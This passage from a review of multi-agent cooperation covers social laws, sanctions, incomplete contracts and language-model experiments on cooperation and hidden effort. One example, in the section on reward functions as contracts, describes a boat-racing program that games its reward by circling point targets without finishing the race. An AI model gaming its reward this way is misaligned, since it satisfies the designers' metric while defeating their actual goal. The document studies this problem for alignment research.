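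An agent's motivations affect whether it asks for help, whether it agrees to help another agent, and whether it continues helping. An agent with a goal first compares its possible plans. If a plan needs other agents, it considers what they can do and how much it trusts them. An agent that receives a request considers how much it trusts the sender, as well as the actions, goals and plans it would be committing itself to. It may help even when it gains no direct benefit, if one of its motivations gives it a reason. Its commitment is nominal at first and becomes full once enough others have agreed to take part.

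Even then, a helper will probably stop if its motivations change and it no longer has a reason to help. Partners who do not know it has stopped may carry on with work that depends on actions it never performed. Levesque and colleagues' convoy drivers could not give up without telling their partners. Griffiths accepts that autonomous agents cannot offer such a guarantee, and has them manage the risk through trust, which they update as they interact.

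A simple calculation shows why trust matters. Suppose a warehouse robot can do a job alone in 10 minutes or with help in 6. If the helper leaves just before the end, the robot has to start again alone and takes 16 minutes in total. If the probability that the helper stays is p, the expected time with help is

6p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 10p

This is less than 10 minutes only if p is above 0.6. A robot that trusts its partner less than that should work alone. The freedom to leave can therefore prevent cooperation that might have benefited both robots, even when neither robot leaves.

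Griffiths implemented the framework in a simulated warehouse, mainly to demonstrate it. The thesis describes in detail how free agents could cooperate, but it does not provide evidence that they would do better than agents that cannot leave.

### Laws fixed at design time

Two robots about to collide may not have time to bargain. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) propose settling common conflicts in advance. They had in mind a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford, with members of the department each programming their own. A single programmer could not reasonably control them all, but without common rules the robots might have to negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with appeals.

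A social law is a rule that all programmers build into their agents and can expect every other programmer to build in too. If all robots keep to the right of a path, they never meet head-on, and they don't need a controller or negotiation. Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each forbidding action a in any state where condition φ is true. For a speed limit, a could be "drive faster than 50 km/h" and φ "in town".

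Such a law restricts each car but also lets it predict what the others will do. A car that takes five seconds to cross a junction can set off if the nearest approaching car is at least 70 metres away, because at 50 km/h that car needs at least five seconds to arrive. If the approaching car might be doing 100 km/h, the gap has to be about 140 metres.

A law that is too strict makes agents safe but inefficient, as Shoham and Tennenholtz show for robots on a square grid. Their first traffic law makes all robots follow one winding route through every point of the grid. The robots never collide, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring point.

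A more flexible law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid. The first robot to reach a junction has right of way, and within the blocks between streets robots follow a more complicated pattern of moving and waiting. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes about t + 2n. A robot crossing a large grid takes up to three times as long as it would alone but uses almost no extra energy, because waiting uses none. The robots can also choose where to go and in what order. These guarantees hold only if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid and each can detect robots next to it.

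Shoham and Tennenholtz argue that each agent should have enough freedom to reach its own goals but not enough to stop others from reaching theirs. In their general model, the designer lists the states that agents may need to move between. The law must leave every agent a permitted way to do so, whatever the others do within the law. Finding such a law automatically is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. If several laws pass this test, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, would choose one that restricts agents as little as possible, so that agents can adapt if their abilities or goals change.

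### A speed limit in an emergency

A social law depends on every programmer's cooperation. A system's operator can instead impose a rule through regimentation, which makes breaking it impossible, or through sanctioning, which only attaches a penalty. The table shows how each approach affects a car that needs to exceed a 50 km/h limit to get an injured passenger to hospital.

| | Who makes the limit hold | What the car can do in the emergency | What other cars can rely on |
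|---|---|---|---|
| **Social law** | Every programmer builds it into its own cars | Speed only if the law already contains an exception | No car exceeds 50 km/h, if every programmer has complied |
| **Regimentation** | The operator fits every car with a speed limiter | Speed only if the limiter has an override | No car exceeds 50 km/h, whatever its programmer wanted |
| **Sanctioning** | Somebody detects speeding and fines it | Speed, then pay the fine or have it waived | Most cars keep to 50 km/h, if the fine outweighs the gain from speeding |

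Regimentation means making a rule impossible to break. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a thesis on formal models of institutions, includes under this term both putting up a ticket barrier and programming an agent so that it cannot board a train without a ticket. Regimentation has the advantage that it works even on agents that would rather break the rule, and nobody has to catch violators afterwards. King objects that a suitable barrier is not always possible, and that breaking a rule is sometimes justified, such as when an agent has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency.

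A designer who foresees emergencies can meet the second objection by writing an exception into the law, but other cars then lose some of their guarantee. A car waiting at the junction has to allow for 140 metres again, unless it can recognise that an approaching car has an emergency. Emergencies that nobody foresaw remain a problem.

Sanctioning deals with unforeseen cases by leaving the judgement to the agent, so the author of a rule does not have to list every good reason for breaking it. If the fine for speeding is 100 euros, a car with an injured passenger will probably speed, while one that would only save its owner two minutes probably will not. However, the decision depends on how much the agent wants to break the rule, not on how good its reason is, so a car will also speed for an owner who values two minutes at more than 100 euros.

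It is fairer to waive a fine when an agent has a good reason for breaking a rule. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language that keeps rules separate from the conditions for punishing violations. In the paper's example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to meet an obligation. If Alice fails, the program creates a fine unless it has a record that Alice is in an emergency. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine or face removal from the system. Agents can thus enforce rules on each other, including on the agents that punish. Still, an agent whose emergency is not on record is fined like any other offender.

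Yan and colleagues say that sanctioning encourages agents to obey while preserving their autonomy. How much autonomy it preserves depends on the size of the penalty. A fine large enough to deter every car from speeding, even one carrying an injured passenger, leads to the same behaviour as a speed limiter.

### When the rule is wrong

A bad rule also does more damage if agents cannot break it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a road 10 kilometres long with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros. The system's designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so every car that obeys the limit takes too long.

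They write a rule as four parts: the condition under which it applies, what it requires or forbids, when it lapses and the sanction. The designer can relax the speed limit by changing any of the first three:

- it could apply only in heavy traffic;
- the limit could rise to 20 km/h, which reduces the trip to 30 minutes;
- it could lapse halfway along the road.

Alternatively, the designer could keep the rule and cut the fine to 5 euros, expecting more cars to break it. Rules can also be too weak. If cars often ignore a 50 km/h limit meant to reduce noise, the designer could raise the fine, extend the limit to nearby streets or allow only scooters that cannot exceed 50 km/h. The scooter rule comes close to regimentation, since a driver who obeys it cannot speed.

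Dell'Anna and colleagues want a system to make such revisions while running, using records of which agents obeyed each rule and whether the system met its goals. Those records are more useful if some agents break the rules. If the cars that speed are the only ones to leave the road in time, the designer can infer that the limit is too low. Speed limiters would prevent that comparison. But the proposal is preliminary. It contains no experiments and assumes that the system detects every violation.

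### Agents from other designers

A designer building a social law needs to know that the other designers will follow it. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that the theory had taken obedience for granted. If each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. A robot has reason to obey a law to keep right, because going left while the others keep right risks a collision. But an agent in Cleanup has reason to break a law that tells agents to take turns at the river, because it collects more apples if it skips its turn.

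Systems open to outside agents make the problem worse. King notes that their membership changes over time and that the agents come from various programmers, so the operator cannot easily reprogram them. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) write in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* that no central control over agents is possible on the Web. Their main example is a vaccination programme in which software agents act for patients and medical staff. A patient registered at a clinic in one country wants a vaccination near his current home in another. Each country has its own policy on who is eligible, and the policies may change often, for instance when a new variant of the virus appears.

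An agent with last month's policy built in would soon give wrong answers, so agents need to read the current rules and work out which apply. The operator can still use regimentation for resources it controls, for example by keeping the vaccine cold store locked until someone authorised arrives. For everything else, the operator has to rely on agents having a reason to comply.

### Deciding whether to accept a rule

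Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi apply the idea of goal adoption to norms, which are rules stating what agents must, may or must not do. An agent with norm autonomy treats a new norm much as Castelfranchi's van treats a request. The agent first has to believe that the norm exists and applies to it, and then decides whether to make compliance one of its goals. Even after accepting a norm, the agent may break it when another goal matters more.

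A speed limiter bypasses all of this, since a car can comply without representing the limit. Yan and colleagues reviewed agent designs from the same research tradition and found that most bypass it too, by removing forbidden actions from an agent's options before it chooses. This is regimentation inside the agent. A few designs let an agent weigh a violation against its other aims, for example by ranking plans by how much each breaks the rules.

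An agent may accept a norm because it fears a fine, respects the authority behind the norm, shares the norm's purpose or holds that agents should obey norms in general. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues against reducing norms to sanctions, incentives and utility. A car that keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine has no reason to do so on an empty road without cameras, whereas one that accepts the limit as a way to protect people still does. Norm autonomy therefore draws on intrinsic motives as well as outside penalties. It also gives the operator less certainty, because an agent that can accept norms for its own reasons can also reject them.

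### Contracts that leave room

Virginia Dignum's doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), presents OperA, an organisational model that combines fixed rules with free agents. An earlier version appears in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002). OperA assumes that outside designers build the agents and that their inner workings are hidden from the organisation. It has three layers, which a delivery company can illustrate.

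The organisational model describes the company before anyone joins it. It contains the roles, the norms, a common language and scripts for typical interactions. One role might be a courier, with the goal of delivering parcels by noon and a duty to observe speed limits.

In the social model, actual agents fill the roles. To become a courier, an agent signs a social contract that commits it to the goals and rules of the role. Dignum and colleagues compare this to an employment contract. The agent joins for its own reasons, perhaps to earn money for its principal, and does not need to care about the company's aims or even know them.

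The interaction model covers the interaction contracts that agents then make with each other. These usually follow the company's scripts, but if its social contracts allow it, two couriers could agree to swap parcels in a way nobody planned.

Contracts thus set out what each agent owes and usually leave open how it delivers, though the company can limit this executive autonomy by specifying in a role's conditions how a task must be done. Motivational autonomy matters most when the agent decides whether to join and take on the role's goals. Agents can break these contracts and those in Singh's marketplace, but not those in Christoffersen and colleagues' augmented game. If an agent breaks its social contract, the company can punish it but cannot directly change its internal workings.

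*Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) points out that a group restricts its members but may also give them powers and resources that make them more autonomous. For example, a van that joins a company as a courier has to accept the company's rules, but if it can now use the company's chargers, it no longer has to ask rival firms for electricity.

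## Whether a contract can cover everything that matters

Dignum's couriers sign contracts that deliberately leave open how they will make each delivery. Other gaps in contracts are accidental, or concern things that nobody can check. The contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem have no such gaps, because they can respond to every state and every combination of actions. Huang and colleagues argue that real contracts cannot do this, and that self-interested agents will lose something as a result. Their argument comes from economics, where a contract is incomplete if it cannot distinguish all the circumstances in which different actions would be best.

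### A power plant beside a coal mine

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates the problem using the example of a company that builds a power plant next to a coal mine. The company and the mine sign a long-term contract on the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to list. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but costs more to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it.

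The company and the mine can renegotiate, but bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can do damage before anyone has mined any coal, because a company that expects to be held up may build its plant halfway between several mines and pay more for transport to avoid depending on one of them.

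Hart worked on this problem with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore. In their theory, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. If the power company buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses, so it can safely build next door. But the mine's manager then needs permission to try new ideas and may lose part of the gain from them, so she has less reason to look for any. Who should own the mine depends on whose investment matters more. This remedy gives one side the power to fill the gaps in the contract but leaves everyone as selfish as before.

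Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the gaps may not matter, because people who cannot describe future events can still write an equally good contract if they can attach probabilities to their future payoffs.

Hart explains how such a contract might work. Suppose both sides will learn what clean coal costs the mine, but neither can prove it in court. The contract requires the mine to announce its cost. If the true cost is 40 and the mine announces 60, the plant can challenge it by naming 40. The mine then pays a large fine to a third party and chooses whether to sell at 50, halfway between the two figures. Because its true cost is 40, the mine gains by selling, which exposes the lie, and the plant receives the fine. If the cost were 60, the mine would refuse to sell at 50, and the plant would pay a fine for its false challenge. The mine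 therefore does best to tell the truth, and the contract's terms can depend on a cost that no court could verify.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied with a model in which contracts remain incomplete. Hart has since said that he is uncomfortable with its assumptions, which rule out third parties and let the two sides renegotiate at any time. He also knows of nobody who uses contracts like Maskin and Tirole's, and concludes that people are not fully rational. That explanation may not apply to programs, which can follow a complicated procedure exactly. Such contracts could therefore be more practical for artificial agents than for firms, although both sides must still know the disputed fact. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, adds that Maskin and Tirole's result concerns only the difficulty of describing events,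 and that contracts may be incomplete for other reasons.

### Reward functions as contracts

A reward function, like a contract, specifies what an agent earns for each action in each state. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that reward functions are incomplete for many of the same reasons contracts are. Designers cannot think of everything, covering every case takes too much work, and they don't know how to train agents to pursue some goals. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

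Intrinsic motives can be incomplete too, because a designer has to write them into the objective. An agent that maximises the sum of everyone's recorded payoffs will ignore anything those payoffs leave out.

Adding terms does not always improve an incomplete contract. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may then work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed, so that it does not outweigh a less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

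In Hart's account of ownership, selling a firm to an agent makes the whole profit the agent's own payoff, including effects on profit that no contract lists. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving a robot the true human objective. With a large prosocial weight, a designer can do something similar for a group by making its total payoff part of every agent's objective, whereas only one buyer can own all of a firm's profit.

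One proposal relies on rules from outside the contract. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. If its reward depends only on boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because human contracts also have implied terms that come from law and custom. A person who broke the vase would expect to pay for it, lose future work or feel guilty.

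A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want agents that can consult a community's rules when a new situation arises. Consulting those rules would fill many unforeseen gaps, but it would help less with acts that nobody can detect, where only something like guilt would give the agent a reason to take care.

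### The cooperation gap

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly consider one agent and its designer. Huang and colleagues consider several agents in a social dilemma, under rules that may include contracts, fines, bonuses, restrictions and recommendations. They call any such set of rules a mechanism.

A mechanism can respond to a difference between states of the world only if it can verify that difference. Huang and colleagues group the states into cells, where a mechanism can verify which cell the world is in but not which state within the cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states.

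For example, suppose a shared lake holds 100 tons of fish, the most it can support. If the stock multiplies by 2.5 between months, the fishers can take 60 tons, and the remaining 40 will grow back to 100. If it multiplies by only 1.5, they can take no more than about 33 tons if the stock is to recover fully. A contract that cannot refer to the growth rate has to set one limit for both cases. A limit of 33 tons wastes 27 tons when growth is fast, while a limit of 60 leaves the stock at only 60 tons after regrowth when growth is slow.

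To measure the loss from a mechanism M, Huang and colleagues take the best equilibrium that self-interested agents could reach in each state and compare it with the highest possible welfare, W*. The average difference is the cooperation gap:

Δ(M) = E[ W* − welfare in the best self-interested equilibrium under M ]

Their theorem states that the gap Δ(M) is positive for every permitted mechanism. They also show that the gap is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from missing the best outcome. If these are 0.1 and 2, for example, the gap is at least 0.2.

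The theorem assumes strict incontractibility, which means that under every mechanism the designer could pick, there is a positive probability of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents fall below W* in such states and cannot exceed it in any other, so their average loss is positive.

The assumption therefore already contains most of the conclusion. An incontractible cell does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because the rules could produce a game with several equilibria, including a best one for each state. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often every available contract fails in this way.

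### Effort that a contract cannot see

The assumption can hold when effort is hidden, for example. Suppose two firms' agents develop software together. We start with the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, but add 3 to every payoff and multiply the result by 12, which avoids fractions without changing the agents' best strategies. Each agent now gets 24 if both cooperate and 12 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 36 and its partner gets 0.

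Each agent also chooses between high and low effort, and the contract cannot detect this choice. Huang and colleagues' formula for adding the effort choice gives the following payoffs when both agents cooperate.

| | Agent 2 makes high effort | Agent 2 makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 makes high effort** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **Agent 1 makes low effort** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

A contract with a large enough fine can stop the agents from defecting, but its payments cannot depend on which of these four cells the agents end up in, so agent 1 must receive the same payment in all of them. If both agents are making high effort, agent 1 can gain 2 by switching to low effort. A bonus of 5 for cooperating would raise its payoff from 22 to 27 for high effort and from 24 to 29 for low effort. It would still gain 2 by switching, so no contract of this kind can make the best outcome an equilibrium.

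The loss is small in this example. Once the contract rules out defection, the best equilibrium is for one agent to work hard while the other slacks, for a total of 43 instead of 44. With no contract, both agents would defect, and the formula gives a total of 20. The contract thus adds 23 of the 24 points that could be gained. The agents might do worse if they cannot agree on who slacks. If each works hard with probability 1/3, which is also an equilibrium, the average total is 40.

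Other payoffs can make the loss larger. If the payoff for working hard beside a slacker were 17 instead of 19, slacking would always be better, and the total would fall to 36. The theorem guarantees a gap, but not one large enough to matter.

An agent with prosocial weight λ adds λ times the pair's welfare to its own payoff. When its partner works hard, high effort is worth 22 + 44λ to the agent and low effort is worth 24 + 43λ, so it works hard if λ is above 2. In the original dilemma, a weight just above 1 was enough, because defecting gained an agent 12 on the present scale and lowered the pair's welfare by 12. Slacking gains the agent 2 and lowers welfare by only 1, so preventing it takes a stronger motive even though it does less harm.

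### When contracts can still reach the best outcome

Huang and colleagues prove that their assumption holds in two kinds of strict dilemma, where each agent always does better by defecting. In the first, the contract cannot distinguish the best outcome from one in which some agent defects, much as low effort is undetectable in the example. In the second, the contract can detect defection but cannot penalize it enough. For instance, an agent gains 1 by defecting in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so fines capped at 0.8 cannot deter defection.

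A contract can sometimes still work when effort is hidden. In the example, if the agents' payoffs can be verified, so can their effort, since payoffs of 24 and 19 show who slacked. Verifying only the total would also be enough. Suppose each agent pays 3 to a third party whenever the total is below 44. If its partner works hard, an agent then gets 22 for working hard and 21 for slacking. If its partner slacks, it gets 16 for working hard and 15 for slacking, so both agents work hard. Kraus's cleaning contract likewise paid for the rubbish collected because the manager could not see the robot's effort.

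Huang and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply when a contract can cover everything, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider these conditions unrealistic. That is plausible for open-ended work, but less so for a narrow digital task whose results a program can check. They first wrote in their abstract that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate the loss, then changed this to "no common mechanism" for ICML. The newer wording fits the proofs better, because they cover particular restrictions on contracts and do not establish how common those restrictions are.

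They also answer Maskin and Tirole's objection, noting that other economists have disputed the assumption that the parties will not renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole give examples in which their result fails, but say its conditions hold in most of the incomplete-contract models they know.

### What prosocial agents need to know

Prosocial agents can close the gap only if they know enough to identify the best outcome. Huang and colleagues state this condition in their theorem about such agents. It is easy to meet in the effort example, because each agent knows the payoffs and controls its own effort. It is harder to meet in the lake example. If no fisher knows how fast the stock will grow, even fishers who care about the group cannot tell whether to take 33 tons or 60 in total.

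Motives therefore help most when an agent knows something that whoever enforces the contract cannot verify. If two agents know it, a contract like Maskin and Tirole's might get them to reveal it. The advantage of motives is clearer when only one agent knows it, such as how much effort that agent made.

The agents also have to settle on the right equilibrium. Huang and colleagues prove that a high enough λ makes every agent prefer the best outcome to any worse equilibrium, but agents can share a preference and still fail to coordinate. Perera and colleagues' two households failed to coordinate in this way when both moved their appliances to the same new time. The effort example avoids this problem because, when λ is above 2, each agent does best by cooperating and working hard, whatever the other does.

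### One-shot games between language models

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on five language models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Copies of the same model played 27,000 one-shot games, either Prisoner's Dilemmas or Stag Hunts. The games were set in stories, such as one about two rival companies deciding whether to enforce safeguards. Half the games added a hidden choice of effort, using the formula above.

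The agents received one of three sets of instructions. Selfish agents were to maximise their own payoff, prosocial agents were to maximise the group's, and unprompted agents received neither instruction. There were also three contract conditions:

- no contract and no communication;
- an agreement that the agents negotiated in ordinary language and knew would not be enforced;
- a similar agreement that another model turned into program code, which could fine the agents, move points between them or change their actions.

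The table shows how often both agents cooperated with high effort, the best outcome, in the games with hidden effort. The figures are percentages averaged over the five models.

| Game and contract | Selfish | Unprompted | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced agreement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
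| Stag Hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced agreement | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag Hunt, enforced code | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Huang and colleagues report a cooperation gap under enforced code of 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in the Stag Hunt. The selfish agents cooperated in 82 and 98 per cent of cases, but often with low effort. When effort was not part of the game, the gap fell to 16 points and was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if contracts fail because some behaviour can't be observed. Tewolde and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their games, which had no hidden effort, contracts raised the average score from 0.072 to 0.801, where 1 means full cooperation.

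The gaps of 60 and 68 points measure how often agents miss the best outcome, so a pair with a payoff of 43 out of 44 counts as a complete failure. The payoffs of selfish agents under enforced code were 63 per cent of what prosocial agents got without a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87 per cent in the Stag Hunt. The gap in the theorem is between the best outcome and the best selfish equilibrium. In this version of the Stag Hunt, that equilibrium falls short by only a twelfth of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Much of the measured gap must therefore come from agents that did not reach their best equilibrium.

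The prosocial results are less impressive than they look, because the prompt that told agents to maximise the group's payoff also listed the payoffs, so an agent could read off the combination with the highest total. A score near 100 per cent shows that the models can follow this instruction when their partner has the same one. The selfish agents were also told to be selfish, and unprompted agents under enforced code missed the best outcome only about 13 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 18 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

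Unprompted agents did about as well under an unenforced agreement as under an enforced one, and in the Stag Hunt they did better. They probably did not care much about each other's payoffs, since Huang and colleagues, using games without contracts or hidden effort, estimated λ at or near zero for every model except GPT-4o, for which it was at least about 4. An agent may keep an agreement because it has agreed to it, a motive that λ does not measure. The prompt may also have encouraged this, since a sample prompt that Huang and colleagues print tells the agent to honour its commitment. When agents were not told to be selfish, an unenforced agreement achieved most of what Huang and colleagues attribute to prosocial motives.

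### Fishing in a shared lake

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 simulations in which five agents fished in a lake for up to 12 months. The lake started with 100 tons of fish, its maximum. In half the runs the stock doubled every month, so each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely, for a group total of 600 over the year. In the other half the growth factor varied at random between 1.5 and 2.5. Between zero and five of the agents were prosocial and the rest were selfish. The agents could negotiate a new contract each month.

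Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and kept the lake alive about four months longer. An unenforced agreement raised the catch by about 30 tons. With enforced code, the catch was about 28 tons lower than with no contract when growth was constant. When growth varied, it was about 5 tons lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

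The larger loss occurred when growth was constant, so the contracts' lack of access to the growth rate does not explain it. The agents could have agreed on 10 tons each and had the code enforce it. Instead, many set limits that were far too low, which preserved the lake but wasted fish they could have caught. The agents renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient. One group of Grok agents agreed on 6 tons each for the coming month, expecting to raise this to 10 once the lake had recovered, but the code gave every agent 6 tons a month until the group replaced the contract.

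The results also do not show contracts becoming less useful when growth varied, as we would expect from the argument about incontractible states. Unenforced agreements helped by almost the same amount in both settings, and enforced code did less harm when growth varied. So the lake experiments are good evidence that instructing agents to maximise the group's catch helps, but weak evidence for the theorem's explanation of why contracts fall short.

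Enforcement had some effect on selfish agents. They tried to take too much in 28.2 per cent of rounds under enforced code and 38.7 per cent under unenforced agreements. In a separate test with Grok alone, Huang and colleagues kept the contract the same and changed only whether agents were told it would be enforced. When agents expected enforcement, violations fell from 27.3 to 4.0 per cent in the one-shot games and from 84.7 to 51.3 per cent in the lake.

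### Whether contracts weaken motives

In the mathematical model, contracts and motives support each other. If an agent in the original Prisoner's Dilemma has a prosocial weight of λ and a defector must pay its partner a fine f, the agent does best to cooperate when

f > 1 − λ

A fine must exceed 1 to deter a selfish agent from defecting, but only 0.5 to deter an agent with λ = 0.5. If the payment system cannot transfer more than 0.8, neither a contract nor a weight of λ = 0.3 is enough alone, but the two together are. When effort is hidden, the contract can prevent defection while the intrinsic motive leads the agent to put in effort.

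This assumes that λ stays the same when someone introduces a contract, but people's motives may change. Anita McGahan and Jay Horwitz studied agreements between neighbouring US fire departments to help each other, using data on nearly 3,000 departments from 1999 to 2010. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Is a handshake better than a contract?*, informal agreements reduced property damage by 30 per cent and casualties by 1.7 per cent. Departments that went straight to a formal contract reduced property damage by 60 per cent, but their casualties did not fall. Where a formal contract followed an informal agreement, property losses fell by another 6 per cent and casualties rose slightly.

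McGahan's explanation is that firefighters already want to save lives, and that formal terms can weaken this motive while encouraging work they care about less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of the teachers suggests that the contracts may instead have drawn effort towards property without changing how much anyone cared about saving lives. The departments also chose their own arrangements, so those that started with a contract may have differed in other ways.

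Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder found in laboratory experiments that formal terms can also prevent ill feeling. Students acted as buyers and sellers of a good that usually cost the seller 10 to supply and occasionally 16. The buyer could offer a rigid contract or a flexible one. The rigid contract set a price of about 10, which ruled out a sale when the cost was 16, while the flexible one let the buyer choose a price up to 16 once the cost was known. After a sale, the seller could spend a little to reduce the buyer's payoff by a lot. Purely selfish sellers would never do this, so selfish buyers should always choose the flexible contract.

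Sellers often punished buyers under flexible contracts when the cost was low, even though buyers tended to offer more than 10. Sellers rarely did so under rigid contracts, which were more profitable for buyers. Sellers apparently accepted a low price that they had agreed to in open competition, but resented one that the buyer chose later. Whether formal terms undermine goodwill may therefore depend on how much discretion they leave and to whom.

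A contract cannot make a reinforcement learner with a fixed λ lose its concern for others, although the learner may still neglect whatever the contract fails to reward. Language models are harder to predict, because their behaviour depends on how a prompt describes the situation. When given no instruction to be selfish or prosocial in the Stag Hunt with hidden effort, all five models reached the best outcome less often under enforced code than under an unenforced agreement. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and faults in the code could explain the difference. Still, the result resembles the pattern among the fire departments, where formal terms improved what they covered but may have weakened the effort people would have made without them.

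## What contracts need from the system and motives need from the agents

Contracts and prosocial motives each work only under certain conditions, whether or not contracts weaken motives. Suppose a prosocial agent meets a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. If its prosocial weight is above 1, the prosocial agent cooperates whatever its partner does, so the selfish agent defects and gets 0 while the prosocial agent gets −3. If the two have signed a contract that transfers a fine of 1.5 from a defector to its partner, the same actions leave each with −1.5. The selfish agent then does better to cooperate, which gives both −1.

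The contract protects the cooperator only if something outside the agents takes 1.5 from a defector and gives it to the cooperator. The prosocial motive needs no outside transfer, but an agent with it does well only if its partner also cooperates.

| | What it requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | A shared record of the terms | The agents disagree about what they owe |
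| | Observation of the relevant acts | Defectors escape the fine |
| | An enforcer that can move reward or assets | The fine has no effect |
| | A lasting identity to hold liable | A defector disappears before it pays |
| | A reason to trust the enforcer | Agents refuse to sign, or sign and ignore the terms |
| **Motive** | Control over the agent's training or prompt | The agent stays selfish |
| | Knowledge of others' interests | The agent gives the wrong help |
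| | Stability | The agent stops caring when its situation changes |
| | Protection from exploitation | The agent gets −3 |

### An enforcer and someone to hold liable

The agents and the enforcer have to work from the same terms. A fine written as a formula leaves little to dispute, but agents that negotiate in ordinary language may each understand their agreement differently. Huang and colleagues drew on the Ricardian contract, in which a program carries out the terms but the written text settles any appeal. They had no measure of how faithfully their contract code carried out agreements made in ordinary language.

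The enforcer also needs power over something the agents value. In the one-shot games, the contracts that Huang and colleagues' models wrote most often overrode an agent's action. An operator can do this inside a simulator, but firms are less likely to let an outsider control their agents' actions, so contracts between firms would have to rely mainly on payments.

Enforcement may have to continue indefinitely. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, trained a planning agent to give other agents extra rewards and punishments as they played. The planner chose these by predicting how the agents would adjust their behaviour. The agents began with a 25 per cent probability of cooperating and learned to cooperate. When Baumann switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes, cooperation lasted in some games but not in others. One would expect it to last in the Stag Hunt, where neither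 agent gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, and to break down in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even in games where the planner had to stay on, the rewards and punishments it needed to give became smaller over time.

A fine is also useless if the enforcer cannot find the agent that owes it. A program can shut down or return under a new name, so expelling it from a marketplace, as Singh proposes, may achieve little. Kraus proposed holding the agent's owner responsible. The enforcer could also require a deposit, as in Huang and colleagues' lake simulation, where the contract code could hold an agent's points in escrow. If each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma deposits 1.5 before playing, the enforcer can collect the fine even from an agent that disappears. The lake contracts could also raise the penalty for each repeated violation. To do that, the enforcer needs a record of past violations attached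 to an identity the agent cannot discard, which a deposit does not provide.

Finally, an enforcer that can take 1.5 from a defector can also take it from a cooperator, and an agent that expects to be penalized even if it cooperates has little reason to sign. Agents also have little reason to comply if they expect no enforcement, as Huang and colleagues' test with Grok showed.

### When the enforcer sees only part of what happens

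Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem assumes that every action is visible, but observation costs money. Traffic authorities, for example, install speed cameras in only a few places. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, studied how much a monitor can work out from the actions it sees.

In one example, three robots move between six offices, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Every robot moves at every step. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. Robot 1 moves to B along a corridor with a camera, while the other two break the rule by moving into A along corridors without cameras. The monitor sees only robot 1's move, which is legal.

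At the next step a camera shows robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have entered A one step earlier, while A was occupied, so the monitor has identified a violation it did not observe. Robot 2 could have gone from D only to A or E, and both were occupied. Robot 2 therefore also broke the rule by entering one of them, although the monitor cannot determine which.

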